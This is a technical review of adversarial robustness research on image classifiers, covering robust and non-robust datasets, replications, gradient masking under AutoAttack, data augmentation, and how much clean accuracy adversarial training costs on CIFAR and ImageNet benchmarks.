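No later study seems to have repeated the pattern search on a robust dataset, or measured how much of any particular part of an object is lost. The closest published measurement compares whole classes. If rewriting the images damaged deer much more than trucks, a network trained on the rewritten images should do unusually badly on deer.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a robust and a non-robust dataset, trained a ResNet-18 on each, and recorded how far each class's accuracy was above or below the network's average. Accuracy varied between classes with both datasets, and the researchers concluded that the robustness of the features had no significant influence on which classes did well. This is mild evidence that the robust dataset had not severely damaged any one class. The deer images, for example,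 could still have lost the animal's body without lowering the network's accuracy, because it can recognise a deer by its head and legs, which are usually visible in ordinary test images. The comparison would also miss a loss that affected every class about equally.

Differences in the source network's accuracy between classes suggest that cats and dogs would be better places to look for missing parts than deer. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 32.8% of unaltered cat images but 6.1% of cars, with an average of 15.5%. Under standard training, the class errors were roughly 7%, give or take 5 points. A source network that recognises cats so poorly probably represents them poorly too, and rewriting can only pass on what the source represents. Benz and colleagues attribute the low scores of cats and dogs to the features the two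 classes share.

### An experiment on single parts

A direct test would show networks one part of an object at a time and compare their accuracy. RIVAL10, a dataset by Moayeri and colleagues, already provides most of the material. It has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs sorted into ten classes that match those of CIFAR-10. Hired workers outlined each object and the regions that show any of 18 attributes, including horns, ears, tails, wings and wheels. They did not outline torsos, and subtracting the horns, ears and tail from a deer's outline leaves the torso joined to the legs and most of the head. Someone would therefore have to outline the torsos by hand, at least for the test images.

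The experiment could run as follows.

1. Adversarially train a source network on the RIVAL10 training photographs and use it to rewrite them into a robust dataset.
2. Train five new networks on the original photographs and five on the robust dataset, all with standard training and different random starts.
3. Test all ten, and the source network, on unrewritten test photographs that show only the torso, only the head, only the background or the whole object.

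Hiding most of an image can itself distort a classifier's predictions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs, and a ResNet-50 began to predict classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It was evidently classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image hidden, its predictions were mostly unrelated to the object. A photograph showing only a torso hides far more than that, so a low score from a network not trained on masked images would be nearly meaningless.

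Jain and colleagues found two ways to reduce the problem. A ResNet trained on images with half of their patches removed changed its predictions much less often. A vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as separate patches, can skip the hidden ones and needed no retraining. Either method would work here if both groups of networks get the same treatment. Other routine alterations of training images, such as random cropping, also have to match, because Li and colleagues found that they strongly affect networks trained on robust datasets.

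If a deer's torso is cut out along its exact outline, a network could also recognise it from that shape alone. Showing the torso through a rectangular window avoids most of this problem. Alternatively, the researchers could fill the same outlines with plain grey and measure how far above chance the networks score on them.

Suppose networks trained on the original photographs score 60% on torsos and 70% on heads. If networks trained on the robust dataset scored 20% and 65%, that would support Zhao and colleagues, because almost all the loss would be on torsos. Scores of 50% and 60% would indicate a general loss of accuracy, with no special loss of bodies. RIVAL10 has about 5,000 test photographs, or about 500 per class if the classes are equal in size. A score near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, which is small enough to tell these outcomes apart.

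The source network's own score on torsos would help locate the cause. If the source network also fails, the rewriting had no torso information to preserve. If it does well and the new networks fail, the information was lost either in the rewriting or when the new networks learned from the images. Training another network only on the torso windows of the rewritten images could help separate those two cases. The separation would be imperfect, because matching a summary of the whole image doesn't guarantee that each part reappears in its original place.

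Testing the conjecture about real-world harm requires different photographs, such as deer facing away from the camera or with their heads behind a tree. A network that had lost information about the body should be much less accurate on these than on ordinary photographs of deer.

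## How accurate and how robust is a model trained on a robust dataset?

A network trained on a robust dataset is less accurate on ordinary images and far less robust than an adversarially trained network. Missing object parts may explain some of the lost accuracy, though no study seems to have measured how much. Robustness is harder to determine because it depends on the perturbation budget, the attack and how researchers train the network.

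### The 2019 result

On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 95.25% clean accuracy with standard training and 90.83% with adversarial training. They used the adversarially trained network to rewrite the training images into a robust dataset, and a new network trained on that dataset in the standard way reached 85.40%. Compared with standard training on the original images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 4.4 points, and standard training on the robust dataset lowered it by about ten.

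At an l2 budget of 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy under PGD was 48.20%, compared with 82.48% for the adversarially trained network and 4.49% for the standard one. At a budget of 0.5, the three figures were 21.85%, 70.90% and zero. The new network was trained without attacks, yet it classified almost half of the attacked images correctly at the smaller budget. Ilyas and colleagues took this as evidence that a network's vulnerability comes partly from its dataset. Starting the rewriting from noise instead of photographs raised robust accuracy at the larger budget to 29.40%, with 84.10% clean accuracy.

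They also tried stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a second loss that compares class scores directly. Accuracy at the 0.25 budget fell by at most 2 points and levelled off at 48.27%.

To find out where robustness was lost, they tested the network on three sets of images under equally strong attacks. It scored 77.33% on the rewritten images it was trained on, 62.49% on rewritten test images it had not seen, and 48.27% on the ordinary test set. About half of the 29-point drop is thus a failure to generalise to new images of the same kind, and the other half comes from the difference between rewritten images and real photographs. Together, these two causes don't explain the whole gap to the adversarially trained network, which scored higher under attack on photographs it had never seen than this network did on its own training images.

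### A replication at larger budgets

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in January 2026, also with ResNet-50 networks. They attacked the networks with 100 steps of targeted PGD under l-infinity budgets. Targeted PGD picks a wrong label in advance and pushes the image towards it. The last three columns give robust accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 3/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
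|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

A model trained on the robust dataset has lower standard and robust accuracy than an adversarially trained one. It is more robust than a model trained on the non-robust dataset only when perturbations are small. At 5/255, its robust accuracy was already down to 9.3%, compared with 78.8% for adversarial training. At 8/255, the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10, it does no better than the model trained on the non-robust dataset.

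These figures are compatible with the 2019 ones because they were measured with larger perturbation budgets. An l-infinity perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 has an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the largest budget in the original test. Even a limit of 3/255 allows an l2 norm of 0.65. The 61.6% for adversarial training is probably too high, since an attack that aims at a single wrong label is weaker than AutoAttack, but a stricter attack is very unlikely to raise the 2.0%.

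On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a ResNet-18 trained on rewritten images had 12.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 63.2% for adversarial training and 4.0% for standard training. At 3/255 it had 66.3%, which sounds respectable until one sees that standard training gave 47.7%. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters themselves change slightly, gave 64.0% on the original images. So on SVHN, most of the gain at the smallest budget was available without any rewriting. (This did not hold on CIFAR-10, where the same method reached only 7.5%.)

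A robust dataset might still save compute, because any number of networks can learn from it with standard training. But rewriting 50,000 images with 1,000 steps each takes 50 million passes through the source network, while Crawford and colleagues' adversarial training, with 200 rounds through the data and about eight passes per image in each round, takes around 80 million. Creating the dataset also requires training the source network adversarially first, so the saving becomes large only after several new networks have learned from the dataset.

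### A false sense of robustness

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, reached a more negative conclusion. They used a source network trained against l-infinity perturbations to make a robust version of CIFAR-10, then trained four kinds of network on it. They attacked these networks with 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, using a perturbation size of 8/255. The last column shows results for the same kinds of network after adversarial training on the original images.

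| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 35.35% |

Under PGD, the small network looked more robust than its adversarially trained counterpart, which scored 31.49%, but under AutoAttack the small network had no robustness. When Tsilivis and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four components separately, the one that uses the cross-entropy loss left 52.18% of the images correctly classified, while each of the others left 0.01% or less. One of these, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so any search that didn't rely on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss could easily find harmful perturbations.

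The cause is extreme confidence, which Croce and Hein had found can stall PGD by shrinking the gradient to zero. If a network gives the correct label a probability $p$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to the correct label's score is $-(1-p)$. This derivative is −0.1 at $p = 0.9$ but about −0.00000001 at $p = 0.99999999$, where rounding can turn the pixel gradients into zeros. As Tsilivis and colleagues trained the small network, its loss and gradient shrank on images it classified correctly and grew on images it got wrong. In adversarial training, the loss fell on both groups. A dataset that they had optimised directly for robustness, without copying a source network's features, failed in the same way.

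Vanishing gradients don't explain the results of the other two studies. Ilyas and colleagues also tried a loss based on the difference between class scores, which doesn't flatten as confidence grows. Attacks using this loss caused no more errors than PGD. A targeted attack also avoids the problem. It lowers $-\log p_t$ for a chosen wrong label $t$, and the derivative of that loss is close to −1 when the network assigns a high probability to a different label. This is probably why Crawford and colleagues could reduce accuracy to 2.0% with PGD alone.

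### The dispute over data augmentation

Li and colleagues objected that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly flipping, cropping or recolouring training images. Li's group trained ResNet-18 networks on a robust dataset with different augmentations and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | l2, 0.5 | l-infinity, 4/255 |
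|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Augmentation more than doubled robust accuracy but raised clean accuracy by only four or five points. Most of the improvement came from crops, perhaps because shifting an image by a few pixels makes patterns tied to exact positions less useful.

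With augmentation, accuracy under AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 0.5 is roughly 20%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD. The networks and rewritten images differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the 2019 figure was about right for its budget. In Li and colleagues' own comparison at 4/255, PGD also overestimated accuracy only slightly, giving 14.35% against 12.37% under AutoAttack.

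Augmentation can't be the whole explanation. On the dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had published, Tsilivis and colleagues' four networks scored between 0.19% and 6.94% under AutoAttack at almost the same l2 budget, which is below the 8.24% that Li and colleagues got with no augmentation. Another likely factor is that Li and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data and Tsilivis and colleagues for up to 2,000. On the dataset that Tsilivis and colleagues had optimised themselves, the small network's accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 passes, when its training loss had already reached zero, and its accuracy curves on the robust dataset looked very similar. After the loss reaches zero, further training can only make the network more confident, which makes its gradients vanish.

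The dispute is therefore about whether training on a robust dataset makes a network slightly robust or not robust at all. A well-trained network is slightly robust at small perturbation budgets. Li and colleagues agree with Tsilivis and colleagues that it is much less robust than the source network.

### Learning from the same images without labels

Li and colleagues also trained networks on robust datasets with their three label-free methods. Contrastive learning teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling teaches it to remove added noise. These networks learned useful features, which gave at least 79% of the usual clean accuracy.

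Their robustness was close to zero. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the contrastive network scored 0.23%. Labelled training on the same images scored only 3.52%, so the dataset itself was poor. It came from a source network trained against l-infinity perturbations, whereas the 12.37% result came from a source trained against l2 perturbations. Rewriting the images with a source network trained by contrastive learning raised the lowest score only to 1.16%.

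Li and colleagues conclude that robust features alone are not enough for a robust network, but the results for label-free methods have a simpler possible explanation. The rewritten images still contain remnants of their starting pictures, which are unrelated to the label. Training with labels gives a network an incentive to ignore these remnants. That incentive is missing in label-free training, where matching copies or restoring pixels may well reward learning them. The near-zero scores are good evidence that a robust dataset won't make every learning method robust, but weaker evidence about how it affects a network trained with labels.

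### Why the robustness doesn't carry over

One explanation, which Li and colleagues favour, is that no dataset by itself can make a network robust. If vulnerability comes from the model as well as the data, even a network that had learned only robust features would have weak points, and something like adversarial training would be needed to remove them.

Crawford and colleagues think instead that the new network never learns robust features. Like Springer and colleagues, they hold that robust features are built from small, fragile patterns. An adversarially trained network has to combine these patterns in a way that survives perturbation. The new network, which is trained in the standard way, does not have to do this. It can use the small patterns one by one and still predict the training labels.

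Their check for attacks that exploit a quirk of one network bears on the first explanation. They scored each successful attack by how far it moved the average output of the four sister networks, on a scale where 1 is the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. At 8/255, 9.6% of successful attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset scored below 0.10. If all of those attacks had failed, robust accuracy would have been about 11% instead of 2.0%, still far below 61.6%.

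The same calculation supports the first explanation better at small budgets. At 3/255, 40.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10. Blocking them would have raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to about 65%, closing more than half of the gap to the 83.2% reached by adversarial training. These figures are rough, because the cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary and an attacker whose perturbation was blocked might find another. Still, they suggest that individual weak points matter for small perturbations and shared fragile features for large ones.

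Crawford and colleagues tested directly which features the network trained on the robust dataset uses. They did a second round of rewriting with that network as the source, producing what they call a second-order robust dataset. The search would have to change each starting image visibly if the network relied on robust features, but only faintly if it relied on fragile ones. The new images mostly looked like their starting images, which suggests that the network relies on fragile features.

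This supports the second explanation fairly strongly, at least for labelled training, although it relies on judging sample images by eye. Training another network on the second-order images and measuring its robustness would provide a quantitative test. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) adds indirect support from networks trained on original images. It tracks their accuracy on robust and non-robust datasets during training, and finds that standard training mainly learns non-robust features, while adversarial training suppresses those and strengthens the robust ones.

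The explanations differ less in practice than they seem to. Crawford and colleagues think that training images alone often cannot force a network to use robust features. But a better-designed dataset, such as one made with the optimisation method in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022), has more chance of working if their explanation is right.

### Rewritten images for off-road driving

Deoli, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, applied the rewriting to semantic segmentation, a task where losing parts of a scene has obvious consequences. The network labels every pixel of an image, here with one of ten classes of terrain and objects. Deoli and colleagues combined two off-road datasets into 1,442 images, 794 of them for training, and used two network designs, U-Net and LinkNet. They scored the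 results by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect score is 1.

After standard training on the original images, both networks had an IoU of 0.69 on the validation images. After standard training on rewritten images, U-Net scored 0.57 or 0.58 and LinkNet 0.58 or 0.60, depending on the norm used to train the source network. Both scored 0.68 to 0.72 on the rewritten training images, about as good as in ordinary training, so they had learned the training set but did not generalize well to real scenes. The validation loss rose much more than the IoU fell, from 0.32 to about 2.4 for U-Net and from 0.37 to about 2.0 for LinkNet. Such a large rise usually means that a network is making wrong predictions with high confidence, as Tsilivis and colleagues' networks did. Deoli and colleagues also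 found that the predicted maps looked worse than the scores suggested, and they blame the small dataset and the vague boundaries between off-road classes.

The study did not include attacks on the networks trained on rewritten images, so it measures how much accuracy they lose but not whether the rewriting makes them more robust. The other networks were attacked, and adversarial training against l2 perturbations raised U-Net's IoU under an l2 attack from 0.48 to 0.71, but LinkNet's only from 0.60 to 0.61.

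## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost?

Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models average 87.5% clean accuracy at the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255. That is 12.0 percentage points below the best standard model on record, but only 7.6 points below standard models of the same or a similar design. Both gaps come from VanillaBench, a comparison that Bunzel published in July 2026 because papers on adversarial training rarely report what a standard model would have scored.

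### The gap to different baselines

Bunzel took 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Its four benchmarks are CIFAR-10 with each of the two norms, ImageNet, and CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Bunzel calculated the difference between each model's clean accuracy and that of several standard models. The best and median standard models come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. The best of the year is the highest accuracy published by the year the robust model appeared. The matched baseline is a standard model with the same architecture or, failing that, a related one.

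The table shows how many points robust models fall below each baseline on average. The last column covers only the ten models with the highest robust accuracy on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Models | Best | Median | Best of the year | Matched | Ten most robust, against best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
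| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 29.4 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Adjusting for the year makes almost no difference, because standard models had nearly reached their present accuracy by the time most of the robust models came out. On CIFAR-10, the best standard accuracy was already 99.4% in 2019 and has been 99.5% since 2020. Comparing with the median standard model instead of the best makes the most difference on ImageNet, where published standard models range from 38.1% to 91.0% and the gap to the median is about half the gap to the best.

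The best standard model is the right comparison for someone choosing among all available classifiers, but a poor one for measuring how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy. The ImageNet leader, CoCa, was trained on billions of labelled and captioned images, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no additional training data. Much of the 17.9-point gap therefore reflects differences in data and model design. The matched baseline is meant to remove the design differences, but differences in data and training remain.

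On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten most robust models have an average clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98. This can happen even if adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the most robust models are also among the largest and those trained on the most data, and both size and data tend to raise clean and robust accuracy together. A comparison across published models therefore can't show how much clean accuracy any one model lost to adversarial training.

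### One model against three baselines

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench at 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16, a ResNet with 94 layers that are much wider than usual. After training, its developers applied MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the model's features. The model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

The best standard model scores 99.5%, so the gap is 5.9 points. When the baseline is this close to 100%, a small gap in percentage points can mean a large relative increase in errors. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the robust model makes 640 mistakes, about thirteen times as many as the standard model's 50.

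The matched comparison gives a very different result. Nobody seems to have published the accuracy of a WideResNet-94-16 with standard training. For the similar WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel substitutes WideResNet-40-8, a much smaller network that scores 95.34%. The robust model scores 1.7 points lower than that and makes about 1.4 times as many mistakes (640 versus 466). Compared with WideResNet-28-10, which scores 96.0%, it scores 2.4 points lower and makes 1.6 times as many mistakes.

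The smaller gaps are probably underestimates, because the robust model is much larger than either substitute and learned from a vast number of computer-generated images as well as the 50,000 real ones. A standard WideResNet-94-16 with the same training data would probably score above 96.0%, so adversarial training likely lowered this model's clean accuracy by between 2.4 and 5.9 points.

### How reliable is VanillaBench?

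Bunzel found matched baselines for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of those baselines are substitutes like the one above, and some are quite unsuitable. WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million parameters, has a baseline of 95.34%, which is lower than the 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10, with 36 million. The substitutes also explain how a robust model can appear more accurate than its standard counterpart. On the l2 benchmark, the most robust model is 0.17 points above its baseline, but every model with an exact match is at least 0.8 points below.

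For exact matches alone, Bunzel reports averages of 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity norm and 4.0 with l2, close to the figures in the table. The ImageNet average stays at 8.5 because Bunzel counts all its matches as exact. The CIFAR-100 average falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points, but only ten models there have exact matches.

The CIFAR-100 average also seems to contain a mistake. The most robust model in it, a WideResNet-70-16, has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel places it 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, exactly the accuracy of the substitute network on CIFAR-10. This figure can hardly be right for CIFAR-100, where the best standard model of any kind scores 96.08% and WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75%. Measured against WideResNet-28-10, the gap would be 5.6 points. Other models of this design probably have the same wrong baseline, so 14.0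 points is a better estimate of the average loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 than 17.5.

The ImageNet figure, by contrast, may understate the loss. Bunzel took the standard accuracies from the original versions of each network in a public library, not the newer ones trained with an improved recipe. Many robust models use modern recipes, so some of them are compared against a weaker baseline than they should be.

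Some figure captions in the paper contradict its tables. One caption lists every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, while the tables give an average of 87.5%. Another lists the standard ImageNet reference at 93.58%, which is higher than the accuracy of the best model in the tables. The tables agree with each other and with the accuracies of individual models, so their numbers are the ones to use.

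### Holding everything else fixed

A cleaner way to measure the lost accuracy is to train the same network several times, changing only the perturbation budget. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, did this on three datasets with ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, and WideResNet-28-10 (WRN in the table), which has about three times as many. Each training run made 200 passes through the data. The table gives clean accuracy.

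| Training budget | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, WRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 95.1% | 95.4% | 75.4% | 78.4% | 60.4% | 69.8% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 94.7% | 69.8% | 74.5% | 60.2% | 69.1% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 93.2% | 66.1% | 71.4% | 58.2% | 67.5% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 90.9% | 61.1% | 67.2% | 55.4% | 64.4% |
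| 8/255 | 84.1% | 86.4% | 55.6% | 60.2% | 51.5% | 59.8% |

Adversarial training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.0 points for the smaller network and 9.0 for the larger one. Both drops are slightly larger than the VanillaBench average for matched models, probably because these networks had no extra data.

**Budget.** Clean accuracy fell with every increase in the budget, but small budgets greatly improved robustness for a small loss of clean accuracy. Training the smaller CIFAR-10 network at 1/255 lowered its clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raised its accuracy under a PGD attack of the same size from 57.9% to 86.8%. Training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 11.0 points and raised accuracy under an 8/255 attack from zero to 43.1%. A budget that is too large for the expected attack also reduces accuracy under that attack. Under attacks of 1/255, the network trained at 8/255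 scored 80.3%, 6.5 points less than the one trained at 1/255.

**Norm.** In VanillaBench's matched comparisons on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by an average of 3.5 points for l2 and 7.6 for l-infinity, but the two averages cover different models. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) give a closer comparison in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The same vision transformer, trained for 2,000 passes with each norm, reached 96.5% clean accuracy with l2 and 94.4% with l-infinity. An earlier WideResNet-70-16 that they list shows almost the same difference, 95.5% against 93.3%. An l2 budget of 0.5 is a much weaker requirement than an l-infinity budget of 8/255, so these differences don't show that the l2 norm itself lowers clean accuracy less.

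**Number of classes.** In Hou and Liu's experiment, the drop in clean accuracy was roughly twice as large with 100 classes (CIFAR-100) as with ten (CIFAR-10). It rose from 11.0 to 19.8 points for the smaller network and from 9.0 to 18.1 for the larger one. CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training images per class. But more classes don't always mean a larger drop. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and as many training images per class as CIFAR-100, the drop at 8/255 was only 8.9 and 10.0 points.

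The Tiny-ImageNet result may partly reflect a weaker attack. Hou and Liu's larger network kept 39.6% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report 20.7% for a narrower network on the same dataset, with the same stated budget and number of PGD steps. On CIFAR-10, Hou and Liu's figure is lower than Ye and colleagues', at 45.1% compared with 50.3%. If the perturbations in Hou and Liu's Tiny-ImageNet runs were effectively smaller than stated, training against them would also have reduced clean accuracy less.

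On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 8.5 points in VanillaBench's matched comparison, but with perturbations limited to half the size used on CIFAR. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) estimates a similar loss, about ten points, from a direct test on three sizes of the XCiT transformer. With standard training, these models reached 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%.

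**Model size.** Larger robust models usually have higher clean accuracy. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four robust ImageNet models measured on the same 1,000 images. They range from a ResNet-101 with 45 million parameters and 71.0% clean accuracy to a Swin-L transformer with 197 million parameters and 79.7%. But standard models also improve with size, as the XCiT figures show, and the four networks also differ in design and training. Higher clean accuracy in a larger robust model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it lost less accuracy to adversarial training.

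Controlled experiments give mixed results on whether larger networks lose less clean accuracy. In Hou and Liu's experiment, the larger network lost about two points less than the smaller one on both CIFAR datasets but one point more on Tiny-ImageNet. Ye and colleagues trained WideResNets of two widths without extra data. With ordinary PGD training, the wider network had lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 80.5% against 83.4%. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty when an attack changes the prediction, the two were nearly equal.

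Model size seems to help more when there is plenty of data and a long training run. Wu and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images mixed with the real ones. After 2,000 passes, a transformer with 85 million parameters had 94.4% clean accuracy and one with 302 million had 94.8%. Tripling the smaller model's training time raised its accuracy to 94.9%, slightly more than enlarging it did. The larger model reached 95.8% after 10,000 passes.

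### Has the gap narrowed?

The average robust model has moved closer to the best standard model in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity norm, the gap between the average robust model added to the leaderboard that year and the best standard model was 14.9 points in 2020 and 8.1 in 2024. On ImageNet, it fell from 30.0 to 13.7 points over the same years. These averages depend on which models were added each year (the CIFAR-10 gap was only 6.3 points in 2023), but the overall trend is clearly downward.

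VanillaBench contains nothing newer than 2024 and omits some of the strongest results, including Wu and colleagues' largest transformer. It also omits a one-billion-parameter model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which was trained on more than a billion web images and then on ImageNet. The table compares these models with the most robust ones in VanillaBench. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and the last column gives the distance in points from the best standard model.

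| Benchmark | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | Best in VanillaBench | 93.6% | 75.3% | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | Best in VanillaBench | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | Wu and colleagues | 97.0% | 86.1% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | Best in VanillaBench | 75.1% | 44.8% | 21.0 |
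| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.5% | 44.1% | 13.6 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | Best in VanillaBench | 78.8% | 62.1% | 12.2 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% | 7.1 |

On both CIFAR datasets, the newer transformers gain between 1.5 and 7.3 points of clean accuracy and lose at most about one point of robust accuracy. On ImageNet, the larger model is better on both measures. The 3.7-point gap on CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity norm is also smaller than any in VanillaBench for that benchmark. The smallest gap there is 4.3 points, for MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a standard one. Even so, a model with 95.8% accuracy makes more than eight times as many mistakes as one with 99.5%.

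It is harder to say whether adversarial training itself now reduces clean accuracy less than it used to. Wu and colleagues don't report results for a standard version of their transformer trained on the same generated images, and Wang and colleagues' model had far more data than the ImageNet models in VanillaBench. Part of their improvement would probably appear in a standard model too.

The main 2026 results on CIFAR-10 raise robust accuracy but don't improve on the clean accuracy of Wu and colleagues. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each image and then smooth it before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Their best model has 90.1% clean accuracy and 74.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or 73.0% under a version that averages over the noise. In earlier work, the same network without this step had 93.0%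 clean accuracy and 71.4% robust accuracy. Stalder and colleagues attribute most of the drop in clean accuracy to small differences in training and to using a third as much generated data. This is plausible because the step changed clean accuracy by about one point or less in their own runs with a smaller network and the same training.

Ye and colleagues also add random noise, and train small extra components inside a robust network to cope with it. In November 2026, they reported 76.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than any figure in the table for that budget, with 82.3% clean accuracy. The accuracy lost to adversarial training is the gap between this clean accuracy and a standard model's, not the gap of about six points between clean and robust accuracy. The network they started from had 82.2% clean accuracy, so their method recovered almost none of that loss.

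The 76.1% isn't directly comparable with the other robust accuracies either. Ye and colleagues tested their randomised models with two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and a random defence can look stronger than it is because the attacker has to estimate gradients from noisy samples. When Ye and colleagues reran the noise-and-smoothing method on a small network, it scored 59.4%. Stalder and colleagues had reported 62.4% under the stricter attack and 67.2% under the usual one.

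Closing the remaining gap through scale alone would take an enormous amount of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 300 million generated images to train the model from which the 93.6% MeanSparse version seems to derive. They fitted curves to a series of smaller runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. From a small study, they estimated that people also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some perturbations change what the picture appears to show. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The forecast covers only robust accuracy, so it doesn't show how much clean accuracy such a model would lose.

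## Why does clean accuracy fall?

An adversarially trained network can label every one of its training images correctly, even under attack, and still do worse than a standard network on new images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that both kinds of network reach 100% clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but on the test images the standard network scores 95.2% and the adversarially trained one 87.3%. Some researchers think the data make such a loss unavoidable. Others think an accurate and robust classifier exists, but that current networks, datasets or training methods keep us from finding it.

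### Data that force a choice

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals the label with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features each lean slightly towards it:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

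$\mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$ is a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. If $p = 0.95$ and there are 900 weak features with $\eta = 0.1$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean of $0.1y$ is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

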